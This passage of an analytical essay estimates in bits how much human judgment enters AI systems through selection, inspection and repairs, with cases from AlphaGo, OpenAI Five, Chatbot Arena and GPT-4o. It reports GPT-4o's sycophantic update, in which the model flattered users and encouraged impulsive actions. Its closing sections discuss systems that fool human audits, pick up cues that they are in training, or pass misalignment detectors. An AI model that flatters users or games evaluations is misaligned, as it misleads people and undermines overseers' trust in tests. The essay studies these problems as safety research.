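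Picking one game out of 60 conveys at most 5.9 bits of information, and picking one of the six exploration methods conveys at most 2.6. Both amounts are small, but the choice of game affected what a whole field spent several years improving. That choice reflected researchers' opinions about which problem was interesting and involved no human play.

### Votes on chatbots

Scores contain the most human information when people directly choose the output they prefer. Chatbot Arena, a public website, ranks chatbots this way. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one or declares a tie. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which works much like Elo. All the models learned from large amounts of human text, so they are far from being trained without human data and are useful here only to show what selection by votes can do.

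Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined about 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which has its own models on the site. The researchers found that some companies privately tested many variants of a model and published the score of only one. By sampling comparisons from January to March 2025, they identified 27 private variants from Meta, all shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta had a further 16 on the site's separate leaderboard for images. According to the paper's conference version, the model Meta then made public entered the leaderboard in second place.

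Choosing one variant out of 27 conveys at most 4.8 bits, or 5.4 if the 16 image variants belong to the same list. With 1,000 votes for each of the 27 variants, voters would have supplied up to 27,000 bits, ignoring ties. If the company uses the votes only to pick a winner, at most 4.8 of those bits can reach the released model.

The dispute is over how much this practice raises a score. Singh and colleagues simulated a company whose variants have an average score of 1,200, but they describe the result inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. They also ran two small experiments on the real site. Two identical copies of one Cohere model scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

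LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argued that the simulated gain depended entirely on how much the researchers assumed the variants' scores would vary. In LMArena's own simulation, testing 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes raised the best score by only about 11 points, and this advantage shrank as new votes arrived. LMArena also said that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, and that any provider could test as many variants as the site had room for. The programmer Simon Willison found LMArena's first public response disappointing because it did not address the main complaint, that companies could pick their best score and hide the others.

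LMArena is right about the identical copies. Each score was uncertain by about 20 points in either direction, so a gap of 17 points is unremarkable. If Arena scores behave like Elo ratings, a gap that size means winning about 52 per cent of comparisons. The margins for the two versions of the larger model also overlap slightly. But with margins this wide, luck can raise a company's best score when it tests many variants. If 27 identical copies each had a standard error of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. That is much less than 100 points, but it could still move a model up several places.

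*Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators' technical note, identifies two sources of the gain from choosing among variants. Some of the gain comes from luck with the votes and disappears when new people vote. The rest comes from finding a variant that voters really do prefer, which the operators consider a legitimate purpose of a benchmark. Luck is the problem for a leaderboard, but the real differences matter more to anyone trying to keep human influence out of a system, because choosing the preferred variant brings voters' tastes into the released model. The same would happen if spectators voted on 27 self-taught Go programs and a company released the favourite.

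The rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, still allow providers to test several unreleased variants anonymously. If a provider later releases one, the site marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes have come in. The new votes correct for a lucky early score, but not for the effect of voters' tastes.

Arena also gives providers conversation data from these tests to help them improve their models. This is direct data, so the 4.8-bit limit doesn't apply when a provider trains on it. In a small experiment by Singh and colleagues, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 per cent increased its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as the judge, so the result may not hold for human voters.

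## Engineers who watch, judge and restart training

Engineers receive match results and votes as numbers, and usually use them to choose which version of a system to keep. Choosing one of N versions adds at most log2 N bits of information. An engineer who watches a system at work can notice anything about it, and may respond by rewriting the program, the reward or the simulator. There is no list of possible rewrites to count, so the same limit can't be calculated for inspection, which makes it the hardest channel to bound.

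### A rejection, a fix and a new rule

An engineer watching a simulated robot learn to put boxes on shelves might see that it has started throwing them because throwing is quicker. The engineer could reject the checkpoint, which conveys at most 1 bit. If the team has a list of eight standard fixes, such as heavier boxes or a lower top speed, picking one conveys at most 3 bits. The engineer could instead write a new twenty-line rule that deducts points when a box leaves the gripper too early or lands too hard.

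At 40 characters a line, the rule has 800 characters. Arora and Zhang's lower rate for English was 1 bit per character. At that rate the rule could carry up to 800 bits, enough to pick out one rule among about 10²⁴⁰. This figure is rough because code may be more or less predictable than English.

Most of those bits would have nothing to do with the engineer's taste. Renaming a variable changes the text of the rule but not the robot's training, and any competent programmer would write some of the lines much the same way. If the rule's effect comes down to five numbers, such as the highest speed at which a box may land, and the engineer sets each to one part in a hundred, the numbers take 33 bits. That count leaves out the engineer's choice to punish throwing rather than, say, pad the boxes, and nobody knows how many alternatives there were. The length of the rule's description is still an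 upper limit, though probably far above the true figure.

### Ten months of OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five is a program that plays Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five characters each try to destroy the main building in the other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI trained it by self-play from June 2018 to April 2019. In 80 per cent of its training games it played the latest version of itself, and in the rest it played older versions. On 13 April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none.

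OpenAI Five used some human data. Handwritten scripts bought the heroes' equipment, and during training the engineers randomly varied the purchases using records of what people usually buy. According to Berner and colleagues, this was the only part of the system that relied on data from human games. The engineers also drew on their own knowledge of the game to write a reward with 21 components, which gave points for things players generally consider good, such as collecting gold or damaging a tower. If they set each component's weight to a precision of one part in a hundred, the weights could carry up to 140 bits of their ideas about good play. In a small experiment that rewarded only winning, the program still learned to beat a simple scripted opponent, but much more slowly.

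A game of Dota 2 lasts about 45 minutes, during which each hero makes some 20,000 choices, typically among at least 8,000 possible actions. A record of one hero's choices could therefore take about 260,000 bits. A person watching takes in only a small part of this, but may still learn more than from a win rate over 400 games, which carries at most 8.6 bits.

The engineers changed the program or its environment about once every two weeks. Some changes applied what they had learned, including one that doubled the size of the network's main layer. Others added heroes, items and actions, because the team had begun with a simplified game. A few were responses to new versions of Dota 2 that its publisher, Valve, released during the project. Berner and colleagues report more than twenty successful changes and many failed attempts. Their appendix lists about 25 changes on 15 dates, so the total depends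 on what counts as one change.

Starting again from random weights each time would have taken too long. Instead the engineers carried the old weights over to the new design, a process they called surgery. Suppose they wanted to give the network some new inputs, u, such as the time until certain monsters appear. The old network multiplied its inputs x by a table of weights W. The engineers added columns of zeros to the table, so that

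[W 0] [x; u] = Wx + 0u = Wx

The enlarged network plays exactly as the old one did, and gradient descent can then change the zero weights if the new inputs are useful. New actions needed more care, so where possible the engineers started with the action available in none of the training games and slowly raised the share to 100 per cent. If the program's rating fell during this process, they went back and tried again more gradually.

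Surgery makes human influence harder to trace. If engineers reward a habit in August and delete the reward in October, the habit may survive in the weights even though the final code contains no sign of it. A bound on human influence in such a run therefore has to cover every change that affected the surviving weights, including those the engineers later removed from the code.

### What Rerun shows

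After the match, OpenAI trained a second program, called Rerun, from random weights. It used the final environment and network design from the start.

| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Training period | 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019 | 18 May to 12 July 2019 |
| Surgeries | More than 20 | None |
| Compute for updating the weights, in petaflop/s-days | 770 ± 50 by the match with OG | 150 ± 5 |
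| Result | Beat OG 2–0 | Won over 98% of games against the final OpenAI Five |

One petaflop/s-day is the work a computer does in a day at 10¹⁵ calculations a second. The main text of the paper gives Rerun's end date as 12 June, but the appendix gives 12 July, which is probably right because the main text also gives the run's length as two months.

Rerun used about a fifth of the compute and became much stronger. Its 98 per cent win rate corresponds to a lead of about 680 Elo points. The engineers' repeated operations on the weights were therefore not necessary for this level of play. Those ten months of work could affect Rerun only through the final code and settings, which included a schedule for changing four hyperparameters during training. A description of the code, the settings and any decisions the engineers made during the run therefore puts an upper limit on how much of their judgment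 Rerun's weights contain.

Berner and colleagues point out that nobody could have trained Rerun at the beginning, because its code and environment came from lessons learned during the ten months of the first run. OpenAI does not report two further runs that would be needed to assess the engineers' contribution. One would use the original code on the final version of the game, with the same compute and no further changes, to measure what the engineers added. The other would have software search for improvements, to find out whether people had to make the changes.

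The comparison also favoured Rerun, which trained on the final version of Dota 2 throughout, while OpenAI Five moved to that version only eight days before it played OG. Some of Rerun's lead may come from this extra training, and some from harm the surgeries did to OpenAI Five, since it levelled off at a lower standard. The compute figures cover only the updating of weights, which was about 30 per cent of the cost, and leave out the many smaller experiments behind the design.

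Rerun also needed some human attention. When all the final items were available, the agents began to use one called the Divine Rapier and their play got worse. The team repeated the experiment with the item banned, and Rerun's rating continued to improve. OpenAI Five did not have this problem, possibly because the engineers introduced the Rapier late in its training.

### Repairs after watching

The clearest case of engineers changing OpenAI Five's environment after watching it play concerns the map. Three paths, called lanes, connect the two bases, and human teams usually spread out across them. At one point the engineers noticed that all five heroes tended to stay together in one lane and fight any opponents who came. This strategy brought quick rewards, but it gave up the resources in the other two lanes and made a better strategy hard to find. The simulator was working correctly, so the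 agents weren't exploiting a bug.

The engineers responded by assigning each hero at random to some of the lanes and penalising it for leaving them. The penalty was 0.15 points a second, compared with a reward of 5 points for winning. Before the program adjusted these figures for teamwork and the length of the game, a hero lost more points by spending 34 seconds in the wrong lane than it gained from a win. This change made the agents play more like people, although the training used no human games at that point. The final program still moved its heroes between areas much more often than people do.

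Berner and colleagues later compared training with and without the lane rule and found that the rule had little benefit. The comparison covered only early training, so the rule may have helped later, but it shows that a sensible response to a real problem can make little difference. Engineers who repeatedly make such repairs also risk selecting for play that looks right to them.

The engineers made a similar change for Roshan, a powerful monster that stays in one place. Early in training the agents always lost to it, and by the time they were strong enough to win, they had learned never to go near it. The engineers therefore gave Roshan a random amount of health in each training game, so that the agents would sometimes find it easy to kill. Their list of changes also includes removing some "cheating" observations, presumably information that a human player couldn't have had. The list doesn't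 record whether the agents had come to depend on that information.

Engineers' intuition was less successful with hyperparameters. In August 2018, just before a major tournament, The International, the team thought OpenAI Five was probably not yet as good as the best players. They repeatedly changed the learning rate in the hope of a sudden improvement, but OpenAI Five lost both its games at the tournament. Berner and colleagues conclude that human intuition, especially under time pressure, is not the best way to set hyperparameters, and suggest that automated systems should do it in future.

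On another occasion, a team member investigating a failed surgery found that setting a particular group of 128 weights to zero made the program stronger. The altered version won about 55 per cent of its games against the original. Berner and colleagues think gradient descent missed this improvement because it raised the win rate but left the 21-part reward about the same. The team member had found a gap between what the engineers rewarded and what they wanted, which was to win.

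### Professional players and AlphaGo

Professional players are the people best able to judge a Go program's moves, and several of them had dealings with the AlphaGo team. The public record contains much more about how these players tested and explained the program than about how they changed it.

According to *Go champ recalls defeat at hands of 'calm' computer* (2016), a news report from just before the match with Lee Sedol, Fan Hui had to keep AlphaGo's playing style secret. This may be one reason so little is known about his part in the project. Chris Maddison, who worked on AlphaGo, told the writer Nina Haikara that internal tests had given the team confidence, but that the true test was a player of Lee Sedol's calibre.

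The best evidence that a professional influenced the program comes from the fourth game, the only one Lee won, in which his 78th move exposed a weakness in AlphaGo. Aja Huang, a member of DeepMind's team, said in a June 2016 talk that the team had since fixed the problem and that the program would now respond to the move correctly. The engineers could tell from the position where to look, but the fix has not been publicly described, so we can't estimate how long it took. Lee influenced AlphaGo by beating it, so the change needn't reflect his opinion of how it played.

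Later that year DeepMind published long commentaries by Fan and two other professionals, Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang. The American Go E-Journal (2016) reported that the commentaries covered the five games against Lee and three that AlphaGo had played against itself. They explain AlphaGo's play but aren't evidence that the professionals changed it.

Fan had a more formal role in AlphaGo Zero. Silver and colleagues list him among seven people who designed and implemented the evaluation framework, and among nine who managed and advised on the project. Since nobody intervened during training, any influence he had must have come before or between runs.

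The credit shows that Fan contributed to how the team tested the program, but not that his judgment changed it, because a program can be tested without being changed. Better evidence would be a note that he disliked a version's play and that the engineers changed the program for that reason. The checkpoint test did affect training, but it counted only wins, so a professional's taste could have had little influence on the result. Advice could have influenced the program in more ways, since an adviser can suggest anything.

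### The GPT-4o release of April 2025

When people disagree about a system's behaviour, somebody has to decide whose judgment counts. OpenAI had to do this in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind its chatbot ChatGPT. GPT-4o had learned from human text and feedback, but deciding to release a version of a model is a form of selection however the model was trained.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks before the release. The company ran automatic tests of skills such as mathematics and programming, along with tests of the model's behaviour and safety. Experienced staff talked to the model at length, in what they called "vibe checks". A small group of users then tried the new version in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions. The measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, direct choices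 between two answers, and patterns of use.

The automatic tests looked good and users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none explicitly identified sycophancy, the tendency to flatter people and agree with them. OpenAI sided with the users and finished releasing the update on 25 April. The new version validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. On 28 April the company began restoring the previous version, which took about a day, and it later called the release the wrong decision.

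Both sides in this disagreement used human judgment. The users reported what pleased them in particular conversations, while the testers compared the model with their idea of how it should behave. The choice to release the update or hold it back carried at most 1 bit of information. The sycophancy probably came more from direct data, because the update's training included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

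Willison (2025) thinks the biggest mistake was letting the automatic evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. OpenAI has since promised to give such checks more weight and to block a release because of them even when the A/B results are good. The testers were right to be uneasy in this case, but a fair comparison would also include the updates they disliked that turned out well, and OpenAI gives no figures for those in its account.

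## The outer loop compared with direct human data

The channels described so far can be added up for AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run and compared with the human games that trained the first AlphaGo. The result can only be rough because the AlphaGo Zero paper contains no log of the experiments that led to the finished method.

### A bit count for AlphaGo Zero

Every figure in this table is an estimate.

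| Channel | Low estimate (bits) | High estimate, or ceiling (bits) | Assumptions, low and high | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint tests | 1,450 | 3,100 | One checkpoint in ten passes; passing and failing are equally likely | The rules of Go, and luck |
| Tuned search settings | 10 | 66 | Three settings to one part in ten; ten settings to one part in a hundred | Mostly Go, though people chose what to tune |
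| Architecture | 2 | 270 | One choice among four designs; a full description of the layers | People, guided by results on photographs and Go |
| Training recipe | 500 | 5,200 | A short statement of the method; a long one with all its numbers | People, drawing on knowledge of search and learning |
| Inspection | 0 | 18 | No effect beyond the code; a choice of run and stopping point | People |
| Total | about 2,000 | about 8,700 | | |

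The first row uses the earlier count of yes-or-no decisions. The second is based on the assumption that the team tuned three to ten settings, the range Chen and colleagues give for earlier versions.

Silver and colleagues list 21 modules in the architecture: 3 in the first block, 7 in the repeated residual block, 4 in the part that outputs moves and 7 in the part that outputs the value. Under Arora and Zhang's counting rules, each module takes 4 bits to name, and each of the 22 arrows between modules takes 5 bits. Ten numbers, such as the 256 filters in each layer, take 8 bits each. The total is about 270 bits, which is an overestimate because any expert in 2017 already knew what a residual block was.

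The training recipe has about two dozen numbers. For example, the program sampled its training positions from the latest 500,000 games and chose the first 30 moves of each game partly at random. At 8 bits each, the numbers take about 190 bits. The rest of the high estimate is 5,000 characters of English, at 1 bit per character, to explain how search and training fit together. An expert who would have picked similar numbers anyway might need only 500 characters.

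The figure for Inspection is small because it counts only the choice of when to stop (one of 3,100 checkpoints, or 11.6 bits) and which run to keep (6.6 bits if there were 100). As with Rerun, anything the engineers learned by watching earlier versions could reach the weights only through the code and settings, which the other rows already cover.

The results of games between programs determined the choices in the first two rows. Excluding those rows, the engineers' judgment amounts to 500 to 5,500 bits, nearly all of it about how to search and how to train a network.

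This count has a weakness because Arora and Zhang ask only for a description that reproduces a network's performance. A description of AlphaGo Zero could do that without reproducing its style of play, which may depend on details of the code that the paper leaves out. The length of the whole program gives a more rigorous ceiling. If the program had 10,000 lines of 40 characters each, which is a guess, the ceiling would be 400,000 bits, though most of those would be routine programming.

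### The human games behind the first AlphaGo

In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained AlphaGo's policy network, which suggests moves, on 28.4 million positions from the KGS server, each paired with the move a strong player chose. A Go board has 361 points, so one move carries at most log2 361, or about 8.5, bits of information, and all 28.4 million moves carry at most 241 million bits.

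That is too high, because good players choose among a few sensible moves. A network's prediction loss gives a better figure. It is the average of log2(1/p), where p is the probability the network gave to the move the player made. This is the number of bits per move needed to record the games for someone who already has the network. It is still an upper limit, because no predictor can have an average loss below the real uncertainty in the players' choices.

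There are three ways to estimate it:

- According to *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation* (2017), AlphaGo's network ranked the human move first 55.7 per cent of the time and had it in its top five almost 90 per cent of the time. A record could specify whether each move was the first choice, one of the next four or something else, and then which one. An efficient code would need about 2.9 bits a move, or 81 million in all.
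- Clark and Storkey (2014), in *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*, report that an earlier network gave the expert's move an average probability of 0.1312 on KGS games. This looks like a geometric average, since an ordinary one would surely be higher for a network whose first choice was right 44.4 per cent of the time. If so, the loss was again about 2.9 bits.
- *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) gives losses from 1.36 to 1.48 on a collection of professional games, depending on the settings. If these are in nats, as seems likely, a move carries about 2 bits and the total is 57 million.

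The last estimate applies a newer network's result on professional games to KGS games, so it may be a little low. None of the figures includes a further 8 million human positions, from the Tygem server, used to train AlphaGo's fast rollout policy.

### Preference data and text

When developers train a language model on preferences, a person sees two answers and picks the better one, which supplies at most 1 bit. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes about 1.4 million such comparisons that Meta collected for its chat models, so the choices supply at most 1.4 million bits. The people comparing answers also rated how much better their choice was on a four-level scale, which adds at most 2 bits per comparison. If training uses those ratings as well, the maximum is 3 bits per comparison, or 4.2 million in all.

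Pretraining text is far larger. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained a model called Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They also fitted a formula to the measured losses of many smaller models, to predict loss from a model's size and its amount of training text. For Chinchilla, the formula predicts a loss of about 1.94 nats, or 2.8 bits, per token, which comes to 3.9 trillion bits over the whole training text. A token is roughly four characters of English, so the predicted loss is about 0.7 bits per character, within the range of 0.6 to 1.3 that Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 and that Arora and Zhang cite.

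| Source of direct data | Estimated bits | Ratio to AlphaGo Zero's total | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons for Llama 2 | 1.4 million | 160 to 700 | 2 to 3 |
| Human games for the first AlphaGo | 57 to 241 million | 6,500 to 120,000 | 4 to 5 |
| Text for Chinchilla | 3.9 trillion | 450 million to 2 billion | about 9 |

With the stricter ceiling of 400,000 bits for the outer loop, the human games still supply at least 140 times as much information, and the text about ten million times as much, but the comparisons supply only 3.5 times as much. Whether selection supplies far less information than preference data therefore depends on how one counts the engineers' code, but it supplies far less than the games and text either way.

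### How much of the data a network absorbs

These totals are upper limits on the information the data could pass on, and a network may absorb much less. Much human data is redundant. AlphaGo's policy network trained for 340 million steps on 16 positions at a time, so it processed each position about 190 times, including rotated and reflected copies, though the first time supplied all the information about the player's choice.

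The results of the 160,000 games carry at most 160,000 bits, but each result is repeated at every one of the game's roughly 184 positions. When Silver and colleagues trained a network on these positions to predict the winner, it memorised the games. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the positions it had seen and 0.37 on new ones. The team solved this by training on 30 million positions from self-play, each from a different game, which brought the errors to 0.226 and 0.234 respectively. For the same reason, when Silver and colleagues trained a network on human games for the AlphaGo Zero paper, they gave errors about the winner only a hundredth of the usual weight.

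Move prediction involved much less memorising. Clark and Storkey's network gave the expert's move an average probability of 0.1367 on its training positions, against 0.1312 on new ones. If both are geometric averages, each training move takes 0.06 fewer bits to encode than a new one, a saving of about 900,000 bits over 14.7 million positions. This is a rough measure of what the network retained about particular moves, and it is under 1 per cent of the ceiling for that data set. It excludes the general patterns the network learned, which help equally on old and new positions.

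Many of those patterns are also facts about Go, since AlphaGo Zero's self-taught network predicted professionals' moves nearly as well as the human-trained one, so most of the successful predictions required no human games. A fair comparison between the data and the selection would count only the part of each that is specific to people, and nobody has good figures for either part.

A language model's weights limit how much information it can keep from its training text. Chinchilla's 70 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, can hold at most 1.1 trillion bits, less than a third of the information in the text. But even a network that kept only a thousandth of the text's information would hold 3.9 billion bits, several hundred thousand times AlphaGo Zero's high total.

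### General properties and details

One bit of human selection may also improve a system more than one bit of human data. The choice of AlphaGo Zero's architecture, which amounts to 2 bits, added about 1,200 Elo points. The human games contain tens of millions of bits, but training on them produced a weaker player than a day of self-play did. The architecture affects how the network learns from every position, whereas most bits in a game record specify which of several reasonable moves a player happened to choose.

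But those small choices can add up to something useful. AlphaGo's designers took a policy network trained on human games and improved it by self-play. The new version won more than 80 per cent of its games against the old one, but the old version worked better inside the full program. Silver and colleagues presume that this was because people choose "a diverse beam of promising moves", while training for wins concentrates on the single best move. If they are right, the network had learned something from the human games about how players spread their choices, and training for wins then partly erased it. It seems unlikely that an engineer could have supplied the same thing by picking among checkpoints, unless some checkpoint already had it.

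### One bit per episode

The self-play stage that improved AlphaGo's policy network used a policy-gradient method. After each game, or episode, the program makes all its moves in that game more likely if it won and less likely if it lost. In *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab argue that such methods learn only about 1 bit per episode, because the learning signal is the advantage, a single number that measures how much better the episode went than expected. Copying an example, by contrast, provides information at every step.

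In one experiment, a language model practised on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each. At 1 bit per attempt, the training provided at most 320,000 bits of information. The experiment tested LoRA, a method that freezes a model's weights and trains a small set of added ones. The smallest version, with about 3 million trainable weights, worked about as well as training the whole model. This result fits the argument but doesn't prove it, because few weights could also be enough if the task needs only a small change to the model.

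The figure of 1 bit assumes that the reward has only two values, right or wrong. A finely graded score could carry more information. The figure also counts only information about whatever produced the reward, and the effect of a single reward can spread over thousands of moves or words.

Even so, the argument explains why learning from reward takes so many attempts. A human game of 184 moves gives a policy network about 370 bits, at 2 bits a move, while a self-play game gives a policy-gradient method 1 bit. AlphaGo Zero's inner loop avoids this limit because its search also gives the network a target for every move. An engineer who compares eight runs as long as AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run and keeps the best gets 3 bits from 232 million games.

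When a person gives the reward, each episode can convey up to 1 bit of that person's judgment. Developers of language models usually train a reward model on human comparisons and let it score the episodes. The data-processing inequality implies that these scores can't contain more information about the people's judgment than the comparisons did, however many episodes the model scores.

### The genomic bottleneck

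The genome is a well-known example from biology of a short design with large effects. Anthony Zador's *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains* (2019) points out that many animals can do complicated things soon after birth. A colt walks within hours, and spiders are born ready to hunt. The instructions for this must come from the genome, which is much too small to list the connections in a brain. The human genome has about 3 billion letters at 2 bits each, or 6 billion bits. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, and it takes 37 bits to specify which neuron a connection leads to, so a complete list would need 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck and argues that the genome must instead encode rules for growing the connections.

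Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) tried the idea on artificial networks in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*. They gave each neuron in a large network a label and trained a much smaller network, the "genome", to produce the weight of each connection from the labels of the two neurons it joins. Some large networks built this way performed nearly as well as fully trained ones before any training of their own, although the genome held several orders of magnitude less information. On complex tasks, the compressed networks also adapted better to new data. A narrow channel may therefore favour general structure over detail, which supports the suspicion that selection bits and data bits aren't equivalent.

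The analogy has limits. The genome's six billion bits are about 700,000 times the high estimate for AlphaGo Zero, so the genome is small only in comparison with the brain. Evolution filled it by selecting among new mutations an enormous number of times, whereas engineers make perhaps a few hundred choices. Shuvaev and colleagues also optimised their small network directly on the task, so its contents came from data. Their work shows that a few bits can specify a great deal when suitable machinery interprets them, but it is not evidence that choosing among Go programs a few hundred times could produce a detailed model of people.

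### An experiment with different judges

All these figures are ceilings or indirect estimates. To measure the transfer itself, one could repeat the outer loop with different people in charge and see whether the finished systems reveal who made the choices:

1. Researchers fix the game, the starting code, the amount of computing and the program that generates candidates. They pick a small game in which a training run takes minutes, because the experiment needs thousands of runs.
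2. They recruit eight judges with different tastes, such as a preference for cautious play or for early attacks.
3. In each of five rounds, a program trains eight candidates and discards any that are clearly too weak. The judge watches the rest play and keeps one, from which the program derives the next eight. The choices carry at most 15 bits.
4. Each judge repeats the whole process 20 times with new random starting weights. In a control group, a random number generator chooses among the acceptable candidates.
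5. An observer, which could be a person or a classifier, studies half of the finished systems together with the names of their judges. It then tries to name the judge behind each of the others.

The observer's accuracy gives a lower limit on the information that got through. If there are G equally common judges and the observer is wrong a fraction e of the time, a result called Fano's inequality gives

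I ≥ log2 G − h(e) − e log2(G − 1)

where h(e) is the entropy of a choice with probabilities e and 1 − e. An observer who is always right establishes 3 bits, the most that eight judges allow. One who is right half the time establishes 0.6 bits. With 80 systems to identify, guesswork would get about 10 right. Twenty right answers would be strong evidence that the judges had some influence, but would establish only 0.08 bits of it.

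An observer should study how the systems play, because their strength may reveal very little about their training data. Clark and Storkey trained one network on professional games and another on the faster games from KGS, with about 14.7 million positions each, and played both against two other programs. Against Fuego, the stronger of the two, the networks won 14 and 12 per cent of 200 games, a difference well within chance. Two very different groups of players had each supplied tens of millions of bits, but an observer could hardly tell the groups apart from the win rates, and might easily have done so from the networks' choices of move.

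If the observer can't identify the judges, the judges may have left no trace in the systems, or the observer may have looked for the wrong signs. The researchers could check this by planting a known difference, for example by telling two judges to favour opposite corners of the board, and seeing whether the observer finds it. To guard against the opposite mistake, the researchers would give the control group's systems made-up judges' names. An observer who still identified them better than chance must be using some other clue, such as the order of the runs.

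To compare selection with direct data, a further group would have the same eight judges watch the same games, but their preferences would enter the training signal as comparisons. If the observer needed thousands of comparisons to recognise a judge as reliably as after five rounds of selection, then each bit of selection would carry more of the judge's taste into the weights than each bit of direct data, and the ratios in the table would overstate the difference between the two channels.

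## What the outer loop means for AI without models of humans

Engineers may have passed a few thousand bits into AlphaGo Zero. Bits like these would matter for safety if they made a system better at winning people's approval than at doing its job. Kumar and Garrabrant's *Thoughts on Human Models* argues for developing advanced AI that doesn't model people, and this possibility complicates that argument.

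### The independent audit

Kumar and Garrabrant distinguish what people would want after careful reflection from the procedures people use to evaluate things, such as approving whatever looks good in the time available. A model of humans usually represents those procedures.

Their main example is a highly capable AI that designs a mass transit system for a new city. The engineers aren't certain that it is safe, so they first run it in a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, on data from invented cities. The designs look reasonable and come with supporting arguments and measurements. The engineers must then decide whether to trust the system with the real city.

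Kumar and Garrabrant think human approval is better evidence of a design's quality when the system doesn't model people. If the system has information about transport but none about its judges, a design that impresses them is probably good. If it also has information about what impresses them, some of the design's appeal may come from that information, especially when a bad design that looks good is easier to produce than a good one. The judges then no longer provide an independent audit. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to teaching to the test, where a student who practises on past papers gets a score that reflects skill at exams rather than knowledge of the subject.

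They describe the problem as high mutual information between the system's outputs and human judgment. This seems too broad, because a good design shares information with a competent judge's opinion simply because both depend on what makes transport work. The harmful part is information about the judge's mistakes, such as a habit of trusting any plan with detailed maps. A more exact measure would be

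I(D;E|Q)

where D is the design, E is the set of mistakes the judge tends to make and Q is the design's true quality. If the system has no information about E, this is zero. When the judge picks one of N such designs, the choice can raise it to at most log2 N bits.

*Thoughts on Human Models* gives other reasons for avoiding human models. If a bug reversed the sign of a system's objective, for example, the result would probably be worse if the system had learned what people value than if it solved puzzles. A good model of human psychology would also make it easier for a system to manipulate people or hide its activities. Kumar and Garrabrant don't regard their arguments as decisive.

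### Rejecting and repairing designs

Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that avoiding human models doesn't fully solve the audit problem. If engineers see a flawed design, they will probably reject it, debug the system and try again. Over many versions, this biases development towards designs that fool the engineers. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that this pressure is weaker in the outer loop than inside training, where it acts much more often. AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run, for instance, updated the weights 3.1 million times, while its engineers probably made a few hundred decisions.

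An illustrative count shows what rejection alone can do. Suppose an audit catches every visible flaw and approves everything else:

| | Few bad designs look good | Many bad designs look good |
|---|---|---|
| Sound designs | 100 | 100 |
| Designs that look good but are bad | 10 | 100 |
| Visibly flawed designs | 890 | 800 |
| Designs approved | 110 | 200 |
| Share of approved designs that are bad | 9% | 50% |

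The audit helps in both cases, since 90 per cent of the original designs were bad, but it doesn't change the ratio of sound designs to bad ones that look good. Narrowing 1,000 designs to 110 takes 3.2 bits of selection, and narrowing them to 200 takes 2.3. If the engineers then pick one approved design at random, they have specified one design in 1,000 either way, which takes about 10 bits. The chance that it is bad is 9 per cent if they pick from the 110 and 50 per cent if they pick from the 200, so the result depends much more on the pool of candidates than on the number of bits.

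The general rule is

odds(bad | approved) = odds(bad) × P(approved | bad) / P(approved | sound)

Before the audit, bad designs outnumber good ones 9 to 1 in both pools. The chance that the audit approves a bad design is 1.1 per cent in one pool and 11 per cent in the other. In effect, Kumar and Garrabrant argue that models of humans raise the chance that a bad design is approved.

Debugging can do more damage than rejection, because it changes the designs in the pool. Suppose that when engineers work on a visibly flawed design, they fix it 30 per cent of the time, hide the flaw 10 per cent of the time and otherwise leave it visible. Starting from the first pool, one round of repairs produces 267 more sound designs and 89 more bad ones that look good. Now 466 designs pass the audit, and 21 per cent of them are bad. If the engineers continue until no visible flaws remain, 23 per cent are bad.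 Every design then passes, so passing is no longer evidence of quality. This can happen with a system that has no model of humans, because engineers can hide a flaw from themselves by treating a symptom as the cause.

*Norms at a Price* (2026) makes a similar argument about language models. Developers release a model, look for failures, add them to their tests and train again. This removes only the failures they find. Each correction may also give the model another cue that it is in training. A Go program that has never encountered a description of its own training would be much less able to use such a cue.

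### Selecting with a test or training on it

The distinction between outer-loop and in-loop pressure also matters to developers who have a test for misalignment, a system's tendency to pursue something other than what its developers intended. In *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (2025), Matt MacDermott imagines that 10 per cent of training runs produce an aligned system, and that a test passes 90 per cent of aligned systems and 10 per cent of misaligned ones. Of 1,000 runs, 90 aligned and 90 misaligned systems would pass, so a developer who keeps starting new runs until one passes has a 50 per cent chance of getting an aligned system. This takes between five and six runs on average.

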